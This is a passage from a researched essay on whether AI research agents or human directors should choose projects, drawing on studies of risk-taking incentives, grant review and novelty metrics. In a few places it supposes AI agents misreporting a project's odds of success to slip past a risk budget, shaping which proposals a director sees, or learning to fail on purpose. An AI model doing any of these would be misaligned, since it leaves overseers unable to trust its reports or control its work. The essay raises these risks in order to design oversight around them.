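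The oracle therefore changed where the system looked but did not raise its best training score. A researcher may want exactly that, since the score doesn't measure which directions are interesting. But Zhang and colleagues measured breadth partly along directions that the researcher already cared about, which favours an oracle built from that researcher's views. The experiment also can't show that the cards prevented drift, because both versions had them. The evidence for the cards is that the earlier system drifted without them, but that system also differed in other ways.

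This evidence comes from one comparison in one simulated field, using one researcher's taste. It concerns the choice of approaches and experiments, not of problems, because people had already chosen robot navigation, the test of success and the starting methods. The oracle's answers are also a model's reconstruction of what the researcher would want, so they are not quite human choices. A laboratory could keep them closer to the researcher's own by sending the researcher any question on which the oracle has low confidence.

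### Too many proposals to read

Human attention is the most obvious limit on this approach. Suppose each agent needs a new project every week and a director takes half an hour to assess each proposal. Ten agents would take five hours of the director's week, and a thousand would take 500 hours, the full-time work of more than twelve people. A single director working a 40-hour week would have less than two and a half minutes for each of the thousand proposals.

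Experts also have to check results, which leaves them less time to choose the next problem. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post on earlier AI-found attacks on cryptography, describes how much this work varies. Anyone can run a complete attack and see whether it recovers the secret key, but a subtle speed-up is harder to check and often needs an expert.

A director who is short of time may approve whatever the agents propose. The agents also decide which proposals the director sees. If they consider a thousand ideas and submit five, their filtering may matter more than the director's choice among the five. The director could write down priorities before reading the shortlist and ask to see a few of the rejected ideas, but both take more time.

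Relying on one person's taste can also narrow the research. A director might dislike an entire approach for poor reasons, and if a thousand agents consult an oracle built from that director's views, none of them may try it. Copies of one model crowd together in much the same way when they choose for themselves. Using several researchers' oracles would help if the researchers disagree. A committee might not help if it shares the bias against novel work that some studies have found among scientific reviewers.

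### Fields, risk budgets and single projects

These objections don't apply equally to every kind of human control. The case for human choice is much stronger when people choose the field or set the risk budget than when they approve each project.

Values and harm to outsiders matter most in the choice of field, and that choice doesn't take more time when a laboratory adds agents. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. That one instruction covered every such project, though a ban on a whole field also prevents useful defensive work.

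The boundaries of a field can be hard to draw. Finding the prime factors of large numbers is a problem in pure mathematics, but a fast method would break encryption that much of the internet relies on. An agent working on a harmless question in number theory might come across such a method. A laboratory that rules out a field therefore also needs a rule for when agents must stop and ask.

A *risk budget* is the share of resources that a laboratory sets aside for projects that will probably yield nothing. A laboratory might allow agents to spend up to 30% of their computing on projects with less than a 5% chance of success. The right share depends on who is paying and how long they can wait. A foundation with a large endowment may accept that ten long shots will most likely all fail, but a company with only enough money for a year probably can't. The people who will have to explain the failures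 should set this limit. They still need honest estimates, because an agent could get around the limit by reporting a 6% chance of success for a project that has a 2% chance.

Having people approve each project is less useful once they have chosen the field, decided what results are worth and set the risk budget. The remaining questions are mostly about which projects are likely to work, and agents may come to answer those better than a tired director. Some projects should still need a person's approval, such as those that are unusually expensive, close to a forbidden field or capable of harming outsiders. If 2% of a thousand weekly proposals met one of these conditions, the director could spend half an hour on each of the 20 and finish in ten hours.

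## Whether tolerating failure produces more breakthroughs

If scientists avoid long shots because they could lose their funding when one fails, funders who tolerate failure should get more breakthroughs. Economists have a precise theory of why this might work, and a laboratory experiment supports it. The evidence from real science funding is more mixed. All of the evidence concerns people, so applying it to AI agents requires further reasoning.

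### Paying a worker to explore

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employer and a worker over two periods. In each period the worker can use a known method, try a new one or shirk, and the employer sees only whether the work succeeded. The new method is less likely than the known one to succeed at first, but a success would be good evidence that it is better.

Suppose the known method succeeds 50% of the time, and the new method has a 40% chance of success in the first period. If the new method succeeds, its chance in the second period rises to 90%. If it fails, its chance falls to about 7%, so the worker should go back to the known method. This plan gives an expected 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.06 successes, compared with 1.00 from using the known method twice.

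| Results in the two periods | Known method both times | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 25% | 36% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 4% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 30% |
| Failure, then failure | 25% | 30% |

A worker who earns the same bonus for every success can expect only 6% more pay from exploring, which may not make up for the trouble of learning a new method. A bonus for two successes in a row raises that gain to 44%. A bonus for an early success would discourage exploration, because early successes are more common with the known method. The best contract for motivating exploration therefore pays nothing for success in the first period and rewards success in the second, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

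If the new method is very likely to fail at first, an early failure can be a better sign of exploration than two successes, so the cheapest contract may include a bonus for failing. The employer also has to commit to the contract in advance. With a separate contract for each period, motivating exploration costs more and is sometimes impossible, because a first-period bonus for success encourages using the known method and a bonus for failure encourages shirking.

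The threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also pushes workers towards the known method. Either effect can be larger, so Manso doesn't conclude that employers should never fire anyone. Exploration also depends on workers dropping a method that has failed, which is why Manso finds prompt feedback essential to it.

### A lemonade stand with a better location

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory with 379 people, most of whom ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a recipe, a colour and a price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a fairly profitable strategy in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The most profitable location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so a player who moved there would usually lose money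 at first.

The experimenters randomly assigned people to different pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Choices away from the business district, first ten periods | At the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are too low | 47% | 45% |
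| The same threat, with a payout if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

People who earned a share of all profits mostly fine-tuned the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more, but less carefully. 55% kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who earned a share of only the later profits. This last group also had the highest average profit over the whole game, even though they earned nothing for the first half.

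The threat of ending the game early removed the advantage. The payout seemed to restore part of it, but the last column leaves out people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso included everyone's latest choice, the threat still clearly did harm, but the payout's benefit was no longer statistically significant. They also note that the harm depended on how much profit they required. Players could earn that much without leaving the business district, so the threat made staying there more attractive.

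This is good evidence that pay affects how much people explore. It doesn't show how often exploration is worthwhile, because the experimenters put the best location for the lemonade stand somewhere unfamiliar. In real research, the familiar approach may be the best one.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real science is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding biomedical researchers. Some of the scientists studied were supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, and others had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

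According to an MIT News report on a 2009 draft of the study, HHMI appointed scientists for five years, often renewed their appointments and urged them to take risks. Scientists whose appointments it didn't renew received two more years of support. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, had more specific aims and ended immediately if the agency didn't renew it. HHMI therefore gave scientists much of what Manso's theory recommends: time, freedom to change direction and some protection after a failure.

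The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work through 2006. Because HHMI chooses scientists who are already successful, the study mainly compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, rather than with the average NIH grantee.

Azoulay and colleagues also used propensity-score weighting and difference-in-differences. Propensity-score weighting estimates from each scientist's record how likely HHMI was to appoint them, then gives more weight to the NIH scientists who looked like probable appointees. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. Suppose the HHMI scientists averaged four highly cited papers before their appointment and seven afterwards, while similar NIH scientists went from three to four over the same years. The gap grew from one paper to three, so the estimated effect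 is two papers. This estimate is right only if the gap would have stayed at one without the appointments.

In the draft, the HHMI scientists published twice as many papers in the top 5% of their fields by citations as the prizewinners did, and three times as many in the top 1%. The keywords on their papers were also about 10% more varied, a rough sign that they had moved into new topics. The published version also concludes that the HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored new lines of research.

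According to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), the study found that HHMI-funded scientists produced more low-impact papers as well as more high-impact ones. That pattern fits risk-taking better than it fits HHMI simply picking better scientists, who might be expected to produce fewer low-impact papers. But HHMI also gave more money, which could have increased both numbers by paying for more papers of every sort.

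Selection could still explain part of the result. Weighting can adjust for prizes and publications, but not for an unpublished idea that impressed the HHMI committee. If the committee was good at spotting scientists who were about to do their best work, the gap between the groups would have widened even without the appointments. Prestige may also contribute, since HHMI investigators can probably recruit better students and their papers may get more attention from other scientists.

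The draft also compared the HHMI scientists with 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT awards, which went to highly promising projects. The HHMI scientists had about as many papers in the top 5% as this group and 50% more in the top 1%. That 50% advantage is far smaller than the threefold difference from the prizewinners, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

The study therefore gives moderate support to HHMI's whole package and much less to tolerance of failure in particular. Azoulay told MIT News that the study's conclusion was not that the NIH should become another HHMI, and that the right mix of exploration and exploitation was still an open question.

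### Large grants from the European Research Council

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Its grants last up to five years and average about €2 million. If time and money were enough to make scientists bolder, the effect should be visible among grant recipients.

Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, found little sign that tolerating failure produces more breakthroughs. They identified highly novel papers by their unusual combinations of references, then tested whether the European Research Council (ERC) chose applicants who had written such papers and whether its grants led to more of them. The 2022 version, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, describes the methods most fully and covers 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013.

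Applicants with a highly novel paper in the previous five years were less likely to win a grant than otherwise similar applicants. The raw success rates barely show this, because novel applicants were also more likely to have written highly cited papers, which greatly improved their chances. Among applicants with a highly cited paper, those who also had a highly novel one were less likely to win. The penalty was larger for early-career scientists.

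The grants also did little to make the winners bolder. Among established scientists, Veugelers and colleagues found no significant effect on the chance of publishing highly novel work. Early-career winners became more likely to publish it than applicants rejected in the final round, but partly because the rejected applicants became less likely to. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that funders don't reward novelty. The early-career effect held for the most novel 1% of papers but not for the most novel 5%.

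The ERC comparison also showed no significant effect on the chance of publishing a highly cited paper. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the HHMI study. One clear advantage of the ERC comparison is that the winners and losers had all applied to the same programme, so they were probably more alike in ambition. But it covers only papers from the five years after the application, while the HHMI study followed scientists for more than a decade. A scientist who starts a new line of research may need most of those five years to get it working.

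The two programmes also differ in what happens after a failure. HHMI often renewed its scientists and gave those it didn't renew time to recover. An ERC winner who tries something bold for five years may then have to apply to panels that prefer a safer record. In Manso's terms, the winner has money for the first period but no guarantee of support in the second. This may explain why such generous grants had so little effect, although the study didn't test it.

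The Science|Business viewpoint *Novel ideas, bold bets* defends the ERC's panels by citing the successes of their grantees, some of whom went on to start a European quantum internet project. Those successes show that the panels picked good scientists, but not that they would have done worse by picking more applicants with novel records.

### A longer grant or a bigger one

Myers and Tham tried to separate two parts of the package, time and money. They asked professors at the 150 US universities with the most research funding to imagine receiving a grant, and randomly varied its size and length. The professors then chose how the grant would change their work, from options that included taking on riskier projects, working faster and expanding current projects.

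Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A longer grant may be of little use to someone who could lose their job before it ends. The result fits the theory that people need long-term security before they will explore. It is also a problem for funders who hope longer grants alone will make young scientists bolder.

Making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer, about as much as a funder could realistically do, changed the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants mostly encouraged professors to expand what they were already doing. On average, they would have given up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year, so most did not see the length of any single grant as a serious constraint.

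The survey asked about imaginary grants, and professors might behave differently with real ones. It also didn't vary how the funder would treat a failure. It suggests that an extra year or a bit more money wouldn't change much, but it can't rule out a larger effect from a change as big as HHMI's. Myers and Tham suspect that grant design affects who applies more than what the winners do. A funder that offers security and freedom may get bolder research because it attracts bolder scientists.

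### Ending projects early at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, can intervene in projects instead of leaving scientists alone for five years. The law charges it with funding high-risk, potentially high-return research, according to the National Academies. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how its staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project while it is running, whereas most public funders rarely intervene after making a grant. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that managers can quickly end a project that isn't making progress.

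ARPA-E also chooses projects differently from most research agencies, which rely on the combined judgment of outside reviewers. Critics say that approach is biased against new ideas. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) explain in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that individual programme directors have much more say at ARPA-E. The agency can take a chance on an odd proposal because it can stop paying later.

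ARPA-E shows that a funder can seek out risky projects and still be quick to end them. It is weaker evidence that stopping projects early produces breakthroughs, because the agency also uses hands-on managers and an unusual way of choosing projects. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the agency's approach works best for research with a definite mission, on young technologies with a lot of room to improve.

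### Forgiving the scientist and stopping the project

HHMI's patience is compatible with ARPA-E's impatience, because HHMI protects a scientist's position after a failure, while ARPA-E stops funding a project whose prospects have worsened. A funder can do both by ending the project and keeping the scientist. The explorer in Manso's model does this, dropping the new method after an early failure but staying in the job.

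In practice the two are hard to separate, since ending a project often means ending the salaries it pays. Manso also finds that an employer may have to keep a worker whom it would be cheaper to let go, because the promise of security persuaded the worker to explore. Tolerating failure therefore means paying to support people between projects, which may cost much less than finishing every bad project.

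Early stopping can greatly reduce how much of the budget a long shot uses on average. Each long shot in the 100-unit budget uses 10 units, succeeds 2% of the time and is worth 500 when it succeeds. Suppose the laboratory can review each project after spending 2 units and spend the other 8 only if the project passes.

| What the early review does | Average cost per project | Expected value from 100 units |
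|---|---|---|
| No review, every project runs to the end | 10 | 100 |
| Keeps every future success and 20% of future failures | 3.7 | 268 |
| Keeps half of future successes and 20% of future failures | 3.6 | 137 |
| Keeps 20% of both | 3.6 | 56 |

If the review keeps every project that would succeed, it nearly triples the expected value, because the money it saves pays for about 17 more long shots. Even a review that stops half of the future successes is better than none. But a review that can't tell good projects from bad ones is worse than none, since the laboratory pays to start many projects and then abandons most of the few that would have worked. With these figures, early stopping is worthwhile as long as the review keeps at least 36% of the future successes.

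So a funder should stop unpromising projects early when early results are informative. A chemist who wants a drug to block a protein can first check whether the drug binds to it. If it doesn't, there is little reason to continue. But a mathematician's first month on a famous conjecture may reveal almost nothing about whether the second year will succeed.

The review should also ask whether the project has answered the question on which its success depends. Ederer and Manso's threshold instead measured early profit, which was easy to earn in the business district and hard to earn while exploring. A funder that asks for publications after a year similarly favors safe projects, which can usually produce some. If the answer to the project's central question is clearly no, that would be a good reason to end the project, and the scientist would deserve credit for finding out using few resources.

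### Rewards, reviews and computing for agents

All of these studies involved people, so applying their findings to AI agents requires inference. In Manso's model, if neither method requires any effort from the worker, the worker and the employer want the same thing. The employer then needs no special contract and only has to solve the bandit problem of when to explore. An agent that doesn't mind work and has no career to protect may be close to this case. It needs no tenure, and a laboratory can end its project without supporting it afterwards.

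The case for exploring also gets stronger with more agents because, as Manso points out, a whole team benefits when one member discovers a better method. With the figures from the two-period example, one agent that tries the new method gives up 0.1 expected successes in the first period. If the trial succeeds, every agent can switch, and each gains 0.4 in the second period. The expected gain is 0.16 for a single agent and 16 for a team of a hundred, while the initial loss is 0.1 in both cases. A team that large should be willing to test methods with much worse odds if its agents share their results.

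But training can create a conflict of interest. In reinforcement learning, the timing of the score matters much as the timing of a bonus does. In the same example, scoring only the first period would favour the known method, by 0.5 to 0.4. Scoring both periods equally would favour exploration by only 1.06 to 1.00, a difference that training noise could easily hide. Scoring only the second period, as in the lemonade experiment's most successful pay scheme, would favour exploration by 0.66 to 0.50.

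This suggests that developers who want bolder agents should score them at the end of a long project instead of at every milestone. But the agent then gets fewer scores to learn from, and it is harder to tell which of its decisions led to the result. Developers should be much more wary of copying Manso's bonus for failure. Training that rewards failure may simply teach a model to fail, without the risk to reputation that discourages a person from failing on purpose.

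Agents can be reviewed more often than people, because they have no salary at stake and another model can read their logs within minutes. Frequent reviews help if they are used only to decide whether to continue a project. If developers also use them as training scores, or to choose which versions of an agent to keep, each review acts like a small threat of dismissal. Developers could avoid this by keeping the decision to stop a project separate from the agent's score.

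Agents may also need safeguards against abandoning ideas too early, even without outside pressure. In the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, one agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours after weak tests, although nobody had threatened to stop the agents early. This is like a review that cuts most of the projects that would later succeed. A laboratory could require an agent to run a stronger test before it abandons an approach, or have a second agent try to rescue the idea.

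More computing would probably not have helped, since both original agents finished with over half their model budget unspent. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey also changed their plans very little when they had more money. A laboratory might do better to release computing in stages, giving a small amount to many long shots and more to those that pass an informative test.

The people in charge may still be more cautious than their agents. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team running them a 30% target failure rate. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year, because the team worried that the rest of the bank would reject it if it failed too often. The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%. A research director whose long shots nearly all succeed should be suspicious too, because the agents, or the people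 who approve their projects, are probably choosing safe work and calling it risky.

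## Whether worthwhile risks can be recognised in advance

A laboratory that tolerates failure still has to decide which projects are worth the risk. With the budget of 100 units, long shots were the better choice only if more than 1.6% of them would succeed, so even a slight ability to pick out the more promising ones could make long shots the better choice. Research funders mostly rely on expert reviewers to pick them out. A newer option is a *novelty metric*, a number computed from citations or text that estimates how far a piece of work departs from earlier work.

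### A penalty for very novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as reviewers and gave each a random block of 15 proposals. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it. They scored each one from 1 to 10 for its impact on patients, care or research.

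To measure novelty, a librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical subject terms, about 12 on average. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its pairs of terms had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for topic, length and the author's record. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the more ordinary proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

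The study also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the most distant reviewers. Because proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, the reviewers' expertise must have caused this. Novelty could not be assigned at random, because it is part of the proposal, so the reason very novel proposals scored lower is less certain. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge very novel ideas by interpreting them with knowledge that no longer applies, but acknowledge that such ideas might also be worse on average. The reviewers were scoring impact, and an idea that will probably fail has a lower expected impact. Telling a bias from a correct forecast would require funding a number of low-scoring novel proposals and seeing how they turned out, which the study did not do.

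Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in their scores. Averaging the scores reduces this noise, but it also hides the difference between a proposal that everyone rates 6 and one that half the reviewers rate 10 and the other half 2. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks (2013)* describes a US National Science Foundation trial in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals and earned a bonus for good reviewing, which meant agreeing with the group. High-risk proposals tend to get mixed reviews, so the bonus gave a reviewer who liked one a reason not to say so. A laboratory that picks its AI reviewers by how closely they match the average human score would create similar pressure.

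### Whether grant scores predict results

If reviewers can recognise good projects, the ones they score highly should produce better results. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that those with better scores tended to produce more publications and citations.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. It included only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better (lower is better), because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant with above-median citations had a better score than one with below-median citations only 54% of the time. Of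 the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

Both findings can be true. Height predicts basketball ability well in the general population but poorly among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Similarly, reviewers may be able to separate strong applications from weak ones without being able to rank the strong ones. Fang and colleagues accept this and suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among those by lottery or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

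The scores are more useful than the 1% figure suggests, though. Fang and colleagues also report that citations fell by 9.6 for each percentile point, so a grant at the 1st percentile received about 180 more on average than one at the 20th. That is a large difference, since half of the grants had fewer than 128 citations. The scores explain so little of the variation because a few grants had enormous numbers of citations. A funder with thousands of grants cares about the average, so the scores may still have been worth having. But some of the difference may have nothing to do with the reviewers' judgment. Fang and colleagues point out that later grants tended to have better scores and also benefited from a general rise in citations.

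Even a score that predicts success only weakly can be useful for choosing long shots. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 proposals, 20 of which would succeed, and can fund 100. The table assumes that the scores of future successes and future failures follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Chance that a future success outscores a future failure | Successes among the 100 top-scoring proposals |
|---|---|
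| 45% | 1.5 |
| 50%, as in a lottery | 2.0 |
| 54% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 7.2 |

At 54%, the success rate among funded projects rises from 2% to about 2.5%. In the budget of 100 units, this would raise the expected value of ten long shots from 100 to about 127. The laboratory therefore needs reviewers who do better than chance, even if they can't reliably spot a breakthrough. The NIH studies don't show that reviewers do better than chance for breakthroughs, since above-median citations are a much lower bar. If the penalty for novelty falls mainly on projects that would have succeeded, the true figure could be below 50%, in which case a lottery would find more of them without taking up any reviewer's time.

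Neither study could include rejected applications, because the NIH never paid for that research. These data therefore cannot show how many good long shots the reviewers turned down.

### Review before the work and after it

Grant panels review a project before it starts, and journals review it once there are results. Gross and Bergstrom (2021) argue that grant review discourages high-risk research, while journal review encourages it.

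This is a simplified version of their mathematical argument. Suppose the value of a study is how far it moves the field's opinion, and that each study settles its question. Most scientists give a certain idea a 5% chance of being true, but one researcher, who has seen some odd laboratory results, gives it 60%. If the idea is true, the field's opinion will move by 95 percentage points, and if it is false, by only 5. On a second question, everyone agrees the odds are even, so either answer will move opinion by 50 points.

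| Question | Average shift that reviewers expect | Average shift that the researcher expects |
|---|---|---|
| The doubtful idea | 9.5 points | 59 points |
| The evenly balanced question | 50 points | 50 points |

A grant panel will prefer the balanced question, because it expects the study of the doubtful idea to confirm what everyone already thinks. A researcher who only has to satisfy a journal will prefer the doubtful idea. The journal's reviewers don't need to share the researcher's hunch, because they can see the result. Most scientists have to get past both kinds of review, so they need one of the few projects that look promising in advance and surprising afterwards.

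This suggests that some projects look like long shots only to reviewers. The researcher may have good evidence that is hard to put into a proposal. But the researcher may also be overconfident, in which case reviewing work only after it is done lets people waste more money before anyone stops them. The model doesn't show which is more common.

Funders review proposals mainly because they have to pay for research before anyone can review the results. Agents make attempts much cheaper in some fields, so a laboratory can skip more of the early review. OpenAI's October run on about 4,000 open problems came close to this, since people mostly examined what the model produced rather than debating which problems deserved an attempt. A laboratory could do the same in other fields with a fixed share of its computing. This would save less where experts need longer to check a result than to read a proposal,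 and surprising results need the most careful checking.

### Two ways to measure unusual combinations

Many novelty metrics assume that new work combines existing knowledge in unusual ways. They use the journals in a paper's reference list as a rough sign of what the paper combines.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) introduced one of the best-known versions, and *Knowledge and Networks* (Mukherjee and colleagues) explains it in more detail. Researchers list every pair of journals in a paper's references and count how often each pair appears together in reference lists across the whole literature. They then shuffle the citations at random many times, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same, and count again to find how often each pair would appear together by chance. Finally, they subtract the chance figure from the real one and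 divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts, which gives a z-score. A negative z-score means that scientists combine the two journals less often than chance would predict.

For example, a paper on heart disease might cite one journal each from cardiology, statistics and soil science. The numbers here are invented.

| Pair of journals | Real count | Average count after shuffling | Standard deviation | z-score |
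|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology and statistics | 5,000 | 2,000 | 100 | +30 |
| Statistics and soil science | 300 | 250 | 25 | +2 |
| Cardiology and soil science | 40 | 100 | 10 | −6 |

A real paper has far more pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues used the median z-score to measure how conventional a paper was overall, and the 10th-percentile score to measure its most unusual combinations. Papers that were highly conventional overall but had a few very unusual combinations were about twice as likely as the average paper to be highly cited. By this measure, the most successful papers were mostly conventional, which gives some support to people who favour short steps from existing work.

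*Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) uses a stricter test, which counts only pairs of journals that had never appeared together in any earlier reference list. The heart paper would score zero, because scientists had combined all three of its pairs before, even if rarely. Suppose it also cites an acoustics journal that nobody has ever cited alongside the soil science journal. This new pair raises the score according to how hard the combination was to make, which the metric estimates by comparing the other journals each usually appears with. If the two journals' similarity is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pair adds 0.9. A new pair with a similarity of 0.9 would add only 0.1.

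Both methods can be run on millions of papers with little computation, and as soon as a paper appears. But neither measures what the paper found. A brilliant new proof that uses standard references would score near zero, and a paper could score high because its author carelessly cited an irrelevant journal.

### Later and more variable citations

Wang and colleagues applied their measure to all the research articles from 2001 in Web of Science, a large citation database, and followed their citations for more than a decade. Highly novel papers had more variable and less predictable citation counts than other papers in the same field, but were more likely to end up among the most cited 1%.

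Novel papers also took longer to gain recognition. They had fewer citations than expected in the first few years, and the highly novel ones appeared in journals with an Impact Factor (a measure of a journal's average citations) 18% lower than that of comparable papers' journals, according to a summary in Social Science Space. Moderately novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited only after at least nine years.

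This is a serious problem for anyone who evaluates research after two or three years, as funders and universities often do. It would be worse for an AI laboratory, which might replace its models several times in that period. If the laboratory judged its agents' projects by early citations, it would conclude that the novel ones had done badly, and might train its next model to avoid such projects.

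The greater variability fits the idea that novel research is riskier, but it does not measure project risk, because the data contain only published papers. A novel project that failed completely probably left no paper, so the real risk may well be higher than it appears from these figures.

### The disruption index

A different metric, the *disruption index* or CD index, measures whether scientists who cite a paper also cite the older work it builds on. The paper seems to have added to that work if they cite both, and to have replaced it if they cite only the paper.

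The calculation sorts later papers into groups, usually over five years. *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references. *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The formula, as Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, set it out, is:

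CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The result ranges from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, when nobody cites the references. Suppose a paper has ten relevant successors. Six cite only the paper, two cite the paper and one of its references, and two cite only a reference. The table compares the correct score with two ways it can go wrong.

| Situation | F | B | R | CD |
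|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The database has lost the paper's reference list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Another 30 later papers cite the old references | 6 | 2 | 32 | 0.1 |

The paper in the second row gets a perfect score because a clerical error left its references unrecorded, so no later paper can appear to cite them. The third row shows citation inflation. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, so old papers get more citations from work unrelated to the paper being scored. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation (2023)* argues that this makes the index fall over time even if science does not change, and that the index is therefore unsuitable for comparing different periods.

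### The dispute over declining disruption

These weaknesses are central to a debate about whether science has become less adventurous. Park, Leahey and Funk studied about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the average disruption index fell steeply between 1945 and 2010. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, put the fall at around 90% and note that a Trump administration policy paper on research funding cites the finding.

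Holst and colleagues traced most of the fall to papers with no recorded references. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 out of the charts, although the averages included them. In a similar open database, 97% of the papers with this score had no references on record. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 of them, and 93 did have references in the original document. Such errors became rarer as record-keeping improved, so the average score fell. When they removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

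Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' own data were much worse. About 20% of the records they could check were not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Dr. Seuss books, none of which would be expected to have references. Of the 100 papers in the critics' sample, 48 were also in Web of Science, the original study's source for papers, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Even without works that lacked references, the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. The decline also appeared in the critics' own statistical model and was about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

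Park and colleagues make a good case that some decline remains. The size of the fall is more persuasive than its statistical significance, since almost any trend would be significant with more than 22 million papers. The critics have also softened their position. Their paper, published in *Nature* in August 2026, is titled *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, according to VUB, their university in Brussels. The index probably did fall, but by less than the original paper suggested. Curry and Waltman didn't try to decide who was right, but by October Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise.

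For choosing projects, the dispute is mainly a warning against relying on the index. Experts still disagree about how much records with no listed references distorted an average over millions of papers, and the score of a single paper is far less reliable. The index also requires years of later citations, so nobody can calculate it for a proposal.

### Tests against expert judgment

Until recently, researchers knew little about whether novelty metrics agreed with what experts mean by novelty. Shibayama (2026) says that existing indicators have had limited validation and that some studies used weak stand-ins for novelty, such as whether the author had won a Nobel prize.

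*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers (2026)* tested two novelty measures more directly, by comparing them with labels that experts had given to papers they considered new in some way. A measure based on the papers' text gave higher scores to papers with novelty labels, whatever the type of label. The older measure from Uzzi and colleagues did less well. The text measure was introduced in the same study, so an independent test would be more convincing.

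The largest independent test so far is the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, which the UK's main public research funder launched in September 2025. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026) reports that more than 41,000 experts rated the novelty of 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, deciding for themselves what counted as novel. Thirty teams then tried to predict the ratings without seeing them.

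The winner was LENS, a system from the Jülich research centre in Germany. *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* (Demes, 2026) describes how it works. A language model reads the paper being scored and some of the works it cites, then reconstructs what the field knew at the time and which questions were still open. It then looks for what the paper adds, such as a new method or a surprising result, and collects arguments for and against calling it novel. The system produces a score from 0 to 100, a range that shows how confident it is, and a written explanation. This is much closer to what a human reviewer does than counting pairs of journals.

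Ben Steyn, who helps run the funder's metascience unit, said the contest showed that software could detect the experts' consensus more reliably than any one person could. That is plausible, since individual reviewers disagree so much. But coming first out of thirty shows only that LENS matched the experts better than its rivals did, not how closely it matched them. The experts were also judging finished papers. A proposal has no results yet, so a system that depends on finding a surprising result in the text would have much less to work with. And if the experts undervalue very novel work, a system that predicts their ratings perfectly will undervalue it too.

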